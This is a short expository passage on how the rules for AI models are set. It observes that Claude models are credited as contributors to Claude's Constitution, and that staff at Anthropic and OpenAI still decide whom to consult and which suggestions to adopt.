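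People still decide what the rules should be, although AI models have some part in this. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its contributors. OpenAI hopes collective alignment will help keep people in control of how AI behaves. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, though, staff choose whom to consult, which questions to ask and which suggestions to accept.
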